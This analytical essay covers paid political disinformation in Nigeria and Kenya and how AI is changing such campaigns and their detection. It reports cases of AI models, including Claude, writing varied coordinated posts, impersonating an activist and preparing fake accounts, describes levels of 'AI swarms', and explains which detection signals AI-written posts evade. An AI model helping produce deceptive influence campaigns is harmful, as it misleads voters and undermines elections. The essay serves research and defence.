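CfA has published less evidence on Nigerian politics than on Kenyan politics. The clearest Nigerian example from its own analysts is a false story about a Russian hacker. iLAB's analysts wrote in Daily Maverick that two Facebook pages, Igbo Times Magazine and Express, spread the story two weeks after the 2023 presidential election, claiming that Labour's Peter Obi had really beaten Bola Tinubu, the declared winner.

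AFP Fact Check found that Igbo Times Magazine was previously called "Dr Yusuf Datti Ahmed Fan Page", after Labour's vice-presidential candidate. AFP doesn't say when the name changed, so readers in March 2023 may have seen the hacking story under either name. Anyone can open a fan page, so the old name doesn't show that the candidate or his party ran it. Two pages sharing a false story are also weak evidence of a network.

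Journalists whom CfA mentored produced more detailed work. HumAngle and the Nigerian news site TheCable both published articles with help from CfA's academy, which teaches open-source investigation. HumAngle found copied falsehoods in support of rival parties. On election night, 54 accounts posted invented results from Yobe state, which gave the People's Democratic Party 2,316 votes in Damaturu instead of the official 16,649. On 6 March, users posted 268 original tweets saying that Labour had won 19 states, when it had officially won 12. HumAngle also counted at least 306 instances of copy-paste posting under #SanwooluLekansi, which promoted the re-election of Lagos's APC governor. These figures are good evidence of coordination, but HumAngle did not trace any payments.

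Some of the deception may have been meant to make money from followers. TheCable's *How fake Anonymous Facebook accounts spread disinformation and incite violence* identified eight accounts posing as the hacker collective Anonymous. One claimed that Tinubu had tried to bribe the International Criminal Court with $400 million, and ten pages copied the post. Two of the fake pages listed their location as Hawaii, but Facebook's page information showed that people in Nigeria ran them. The accounts also promoted sports betting schemes, so they could profit from a large audience without a politician's help.

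CfA supported a later investigation by TheCable, *Social media amplifiers of Christian genocide claim in Nigeria affiliated with IPOB* (2025), which examined about 165,000 posts on X. The most common words in the posters' profiles were those supporting Biafra or Nnamdi Kanu, leader of the separatist group IPOB. This suggests that the posters sympathized with the separatists, but it doesn't establish that they were affiliated with IPOB, as the title claims, let alone that they were paid.

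Other researchers have also found attribution difficult in Nigeria. DFRLab's *Nigerian government-aligned Twitter network targets #EndSARS protests* (2020) found accounts coordinating around hashtags such as #OneNigeria, but no direct evidence tying them to the government. CDD West Africa's *Online operations Nigeria's 2023 social media election campaigns* concluded that parties were driving disinformation through unofficial accounts and hired influencers. This matches what bloggers told AFP and the BBC, but it isn't a CfA finding.

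CfA has published more detail on a foreign-linked case. Vanguard reports that CfA confirmed 42 articles by an apparently invented author, which appeared 77 times on at least 27 websites in eight African countries. Funders' priorities may partly explain the difference in detail. Articles also stay online with a byline and a date, while a party that pays bloggers in cash leaves analysts nothing to search.

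### Suspensions, labels and a reporting line

Twitter was already suspending Kenyan networks before the 2022 campaign. It acted against more than 100 accounts after Madung and Obilo's 2021 study, according to Mozilla's *Inside the shadowy world of disinformation for hire in Kenya*. A Twitter spokesperson told VICE World News that the company could not independently verify the payments but had confirmed at least one coordinated network. That network appeared to be connected to accounts Twitter had acted against in 2020, which suggests that the earlier action had not stopped the operators.

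*Exporting Disinformation* describes a separate Mozilla study in which Madung found thousands of tweets repeating identical phrases at synchronised times in campaigns on reproductive health. Participants confirmed that CitizenGO, a conservative group based in Spain, was involved. Twitter permanently suspended more than 240 accounts after seeing the research in February 2022.

In June 2022 Twitter suspended 41 accounts for breaking its rules on manipulation and spam. The accounts had promoted a hashtag suggesting that Chebukati supported Ruto. The BBC, which reported the suspensions, did not credit CfA or anyone else with prompting them. Nyakundi estimates that it takes more than 30 accounts to make a hashtag trend, so 41 would be roughly enough for one. Alex complained that he could not work after losing his main account, but a network like John's, with 240 accounts and spares, could absorb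 the loss of 41.

Twitter and TikTok also labelled posts that announced results before the electoral commission did. Cheboi thought the labels helped to deter the spread of false tallies, but he gave no figures for how far labelled and unlabelled posts spread. The labels were useful because fact-checkers could not debunk a tally until there was an official one to compare it with. According to Global Voices, Mozilla found more than 130 TikTok videos containing political misinformation, with a reach of over four million, and concluded that the platform had failed its first real test in African democracy.

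Mapema's meetings with technology companies gave CfA priority access for reporting cases to Twitter. This is the clearest concession CfA itself obtained, but its review doesn't give the number of cases it reported or posts Twitter removed as a result. TikTok told the project that it intended to share its first public data interface, though African researchers still can't access it.

Facebook's removals in Uganda affected a government more directly than any of the Kenyan suspensions. The Ugandan government cut off the internet on the evening before the January 2021 vote and blamed the removals. Code for Africa points out that the authorities had started restricting app stores and social media weeks earlier, so the removals may have been more of a pretext than a cause.

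X, Meta and TikTok have had rules against deceptive networks for years, but outsiders now have few ways to check how the companies enforce them in Africa. Some changes at X have helped paid influencers. Global Voices cites an investigation that found one Kenyan influencer ordinarily runs at least ten accounts, some of them verified thanks to Musk's policies. AFP's report on the seven hashtags mentions no suspensions by X. Shiundu told AFP in 2025 that platform changes and funding cuts had made disinformation networks harder and more expensive to track. Njoroge expects more pro-government campaigns against opposition politicians and activists as Kenya's next election approaches.

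## What does AI change about paid amplification and its detection?

iLAB's early descriptions present automation mostly as a way to amplify campaigns run by people. Cheboi wrote in January 2023 that bots "turbocharge" coordinated campaigns and that people who profit from disinformation had increasingly cheap and easy tools. He also noted that animated images and GIFs were effective at evading Twitter's and Facebook's automated moderation. Making Kenya's doctored pictures of violence still required fairly complex editing software and some design skill.

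In a May 2022 interview with Code for Africa, Cheboi predicted that deepfakes (AI-made video or audio that imitates real people) would "definitely change the game" by putting words into people's mouths. He wanted companies such as Adobe to build safeguards into their editing software early. But he listed bots, sockpuppets and fake accounts as tactics, and did not mention software that could write the posts. The CfA staff whom Stempeck interviewed in mid-2022 discussed AI as a tool for fact-checking. So iLAB documented many of the jobs that AI later took over, but it did not forecast AI-written campaigns. The interviews all took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

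### AI in real campaigns, 2024–25

DFRLab's study of the 2024 Kenyan protests found AI mainly in images. It examined more than a dozen hashtags that defended President Ruto or attacked the protesters. Accounts posted what appeared to be AI-generated images of protesters waving Russian flags and of same-sex couples kissing at the protests, to suggest that outsiders were exploiting the movement. More than 40 of the accounts were created in June or July 2024. Two of these used AI-generated faces as profile pictures, which DFRLab found by reverse image search because the operators had copied them from public websites, one of them from Adobe's stock-image site.

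The accounts used an older method for the text. Seven of them posted an identical thread calling for "constructive dialogue" within three minutes, which is good evidence of coordination. The evidence of payment is indirect. Six accounts that posted both commercial and pro-government hashtags had profiles suggesting that they sold advertising. Twiva, the marketing firm linked to part of the network, did not respond to DFRLab.

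Before Rwanda's 2024 election, a network was using AI to write posts in support of President Paul Kagame. According to an analysis carried by allAfrica, its operators flooded legitimate discussions with unrelated or pro-government posts. They sometimes left their instructions to the model in the published text, which let the researchers trace associated accounts. Operators who checked their posts more carefully could not be traced this way.

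By 2025, Kenyan campaigns included forged television news. AFP's investigation, carried by The Standard, found a fake video under #DogsOfWar in which CNN's Fareed Zakaria discussed the "foreign-funded" activists whom Tanzania had deported. A clip under #AsanteSamia imitated an anchor from a major Kenyan outlet reporting that one of the activists, Boniface Mwangi, had been abducted again. Earlier campaigns had used fake quotes, altered newspaper covers and invented articles for the same purpose. AFP counted views for whole hashtags, so it's unclear whether the clips attracted more people than a doctored newspaper would have.

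### One operator and batches of 50 tweets

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the clearest Kenyan case of AI-written political posts. One person used the company's model, Claude, to prepare posts ahead of Kenya's 2027 election, in an operation Anthropic labelled GTG-54004. The operator supplied topics, talking points, hashtags and often draft tweets. Claude turned them into batches of exactly 50 posts, which the operator wanted to look like spontaneous grassroots comment. Some batches included a button for copying all the posts at once.

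Many posts used #PowerReliefKE and #PoweringTheNewKenya to praise Energy Cabinet Secretary Opiyo Wandayi for stopping an increase in electricity prices. Others targeted former president Uhuru Kenyatta and former deputy president Rigathi Gachagua, and claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart. The operator used the same template to advertise retail brands, with a link in every fifth post.

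Anthropic does not give a total number of posts, but at 50 a batch, 32 batches would supply the 1,600 that Nyakundi thinks a hashtag needs to trend. Even so, Anthropic put the operation in Category One, the lowest of six levels on a scale of reach, and concluded that it failed to reach or influence any real people. The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't directly observe an operation once it goes live, and it says the network included fake accounts and local influencers, who normally have some real followers.

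Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement. It considered the campaign "plausibly aligned" with the ruling coalition because of its tone and hashtags. This is a weak inference from who benefits, as it was in earlier Kenyan cases. The retail work suggests a commercial marketer, but Anthropic reports no payment by a politician.

The investigation began with a tip from OpenAI about someone who had returned to its platform after earlier misuse. Anthropic removed the account and built automated detection for the same pattern of behaviour. But Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic has seen some actors switch to open-source models, which people can run on their own computers without an account that a company could close.

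An AI company's records can nevertheless show whether the people behind a campaign meant to deceive, which public posts usually leave unclear. An instruction to make coordinated posts look spontaneous is direct evidence of that intent. iLAB has no access to such records, so it depends on what companies choose to disclose.

### Which paid jobs can AI replace?

Anthropic's report covers eight other influence operations, several of which went further than the Kenyan one. The table shows which parts of a paid campaign a model can now do, with these operations as examples.

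| Job | What operators have already done with AI | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and rewording | Produced 50 differently worded tweets at a time in Kenya | Someone to choose the message |
| Running personas | Held live conversations while impersonating a real Iranian activist | Accounts and contacts |
| Scheduling | Built a script in Bangladesh that queued videos a month ahead | Working accounts on the platforms |
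| Preparing accounts | Built software for a campaign in Malaysia that made about 1,000 fake accounts look normal before use | Real followers, which take time or money to acquire |
| Winning trust | Invented journalists and local news sites | People or outlets with an existing audience |
| Sponsorship | None | A client with money and a motive |

In Kenya, organisers often handed influencers finished tweets to paste, so writing was never the largest expense. AI saves more by varying the posts than by writing them. If a person needs one minute to reword a post, 3,000 different posts take 50 hours, or two and a half hours for each of the 20 people in John's network. A model can do this in minutes, so one organiser can give every influencer a different set of posts.

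Distribution is harder for AI to replace. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, supported by more than 250 fake commenters, but most of the articles drew little visible engagement. An operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four because a radio station founded by the Russian mercenary company Wagner broadcast its material every day. Anthropic found the widest real reach where state media distributed the content.

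In Kenya, people are still paid to amplify political messages. The Brief's *Kenya becoming a testing ground for AI-driven political manipulation, Amnesty warns* describes young people joining paid "retweet armies" alongside bot-assisted campaigns. A client who wants to save money could therefore drop the writers first and keep paying the people with followers.

### The five signs when no two posts match

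AI weakens identical text more than any other sign of paid amplification. Analysts can still look for posts that make the same argument in different words, but sincere supporters also repeat one another's arguments. Instructions left in the text, repeated layouts and a link in every fifth post are useful clues, but an operator can remove them with one more request to the model.

Timing also becomes weaker evidence of coordination when the posts don't share text. If accounts publish 1,600 posts at random moments over two hours, a new post appears every 4.5 seconds on average, and about 74% of posts would be followed by another within six seconds by chance. The six-second gap in the Malian case was striking because the pages published the same post. When every post is different, an analyst can't use a six-second gap in a busy hashtag to tell which ones belong together.

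However, a campaign that wants to trend can't spread its posts out too much, because the trending list favours sudden rises. Irregular timing may hide the link between individual accounts, but the burst of posts remains visible. Operators who use AI to rewrite articles can also be careless about timing. Anthropic detected signs of the French agency's network when sites in the network published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo within three minutes of one another, even though the tone varied for different audiences.

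An operator who doesn't need a hashtag to trend can avoid posting in bursts. *IO Factory* (2026), a paper that simulates AI-enabled campaigns, describes a shift from occasional bursts of propaganda to systems that stay active over time. Its audiences are simulated, so the results don't show how Kenyan voters would respond.

Posting history probably becomes the most useful of the five signs, because operators reuse accounts with real followers, which are expensive to replace. Forus' *When democracy gets deepfaked* reports that Trust Lab, an EU-funded project, identified 17 major coordinated campaigns in Kenya in 2025, with significant overlap between many of them. Varying the wording of posts won't hide a group of accounts that moves together from client to client. An operator could use AI to fill the gaps between campaigns with ordinary posts about football, but would still have to stop the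 accounts from appearing together.

Identity signals were already weak evidence, and AI makes them easier to fake. A new account can have an original face, a plausible biography and the right flag within minutes. Reverse image search fails when the face appears nowhere else online. Careless use of AI can still reveal links between accounts. DFRLab found two new Kenyan accounts whose profile pictures each showed three women in dresses, with the same art-like style and composition, probably because someone had used similar prompts.

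AI makes impersonation easier, but public impersonation is still good evidence of deception because it can be checked. A fact-checker can ask CNN, for example, whether it broadcast a clip. Private impersonation is harder to catch. In the Iranian case, Claude analyzed about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts to copy his style, and Anthropic believes the contacts Claude then wrote to did not know they were speaking to an AI-assisted account.

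### AI swarms

A more automated campaign would combine these abilities. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) defines a malicious swarm as several AI agents that have lasting identities or roles, share information, adapt to what happens and work together, with some autonomy, towards an influence goal. An agent is a model that can carry out a series of actions. Under this definition, a thousand accounts that repost a central message on a fixed schedule are not a swarm, even if AI wrote all the text.

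They divide AI-enabled campaigns into four levels:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary messages.
2. People direct a set of distinct artificial personas.
3. Agents change messages or targets in response to engagement, with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and redistribute tasks among themselves.

On Anthropic's evidence, GTG-54004 belongs at the first level, because a person chose the messages and nothing in the report shows Claude running the accounts or adapting to replies. The Iranian operation came closer to a swarm. Its AI agent used long-term memory and could keep producing content without a person directing each session, though a human committee still reviewed its work.

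Schroeder and colleagues find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed campaigns first, in which AI writes many varied posts and local people provide accounts, language skills and credibility. This would be close to Kenya's existing trade, except that the posts shared in group chats for influencers to publish would be machine-written. Experiments show that small models on ordinary computers can produce political messages cheaply, but they don't establish the cost of a whole campaign.

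Tests of one model from earlier in 2026 support the same conclusion. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a set of notes on Anthropic's evaluation of Mythos Preview, reports that the model needed substantial human direction and could not manage networks of personas effectively on its own. The fully trained version refused the tasks. These results may not hold for later models, or for open ones without the same safeguards. The lack of observed swarms is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a successful swarm would look like ordinary users, and researchers have lost much of the data they would need to find one.

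An AI swarm's direct audience would be limited at first. Schroeder and colleagues cite an estimate that 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. But journalists and politicians who are online may mistake artificial agreement for national opinion and repeat it on the radio.

### AI on the investigators' side

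CfA has used machine learning in its work for years. According to Code for Africa's *CivicSignal*, CfA's news-tracking system uses MIT's Media Cloud to follow hundreds of media sources in 22 countries, and human experts do the analysis. CfA also uses AI to match new claims with earlier fact-checks, and Meta's systems use those fact-checks to find altered copies of debunked posts. These matching methods work best on claims that someone has already checked, but a batch of tweets praising a minister may contain no false claim.

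Language is another obstacle to detection. Dartmouth's *Working to Combat Propaganda in Overlooked Languages* (2026) reports that Claude and ChatGPT spot propaganda in English and Arabic with near-human precision but are "essentially nonfunctional" in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language. They became highly accurate when connected to KinyaProp, a tool for that language, which its developer sees as a starting point for Swahili and Zulu. Global Voices' *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (2026) describes another test, in which a single Yorùbá word in an English prompt produced inaccurate answers.

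AI's weakness in some languages hinders propagandists too, but they can mix languages or hire local people to correct the text, as Schroeder and colleagues point out. Investigators need the same local knowledge. CfA's staff in the countries it monitors supply the keywords and interpret posts that software may misread.

CfA's recent projects deal only partly with this problem. In 2025 it worked with Poland's Pravda Association on TruthAfrica, which the association's *Why Africa's Information Space Is Europe's Concern* describes as an effort to detect disinformation and foreign manipulation across the continent. In April 2026, iAfrica reported that CfA had opened applications for an "AI for Good" fellowship supporting human rights defenders. Njoroge's published evidence on the 2025 Kenyan hashtags still came from posting patterns and account histories.
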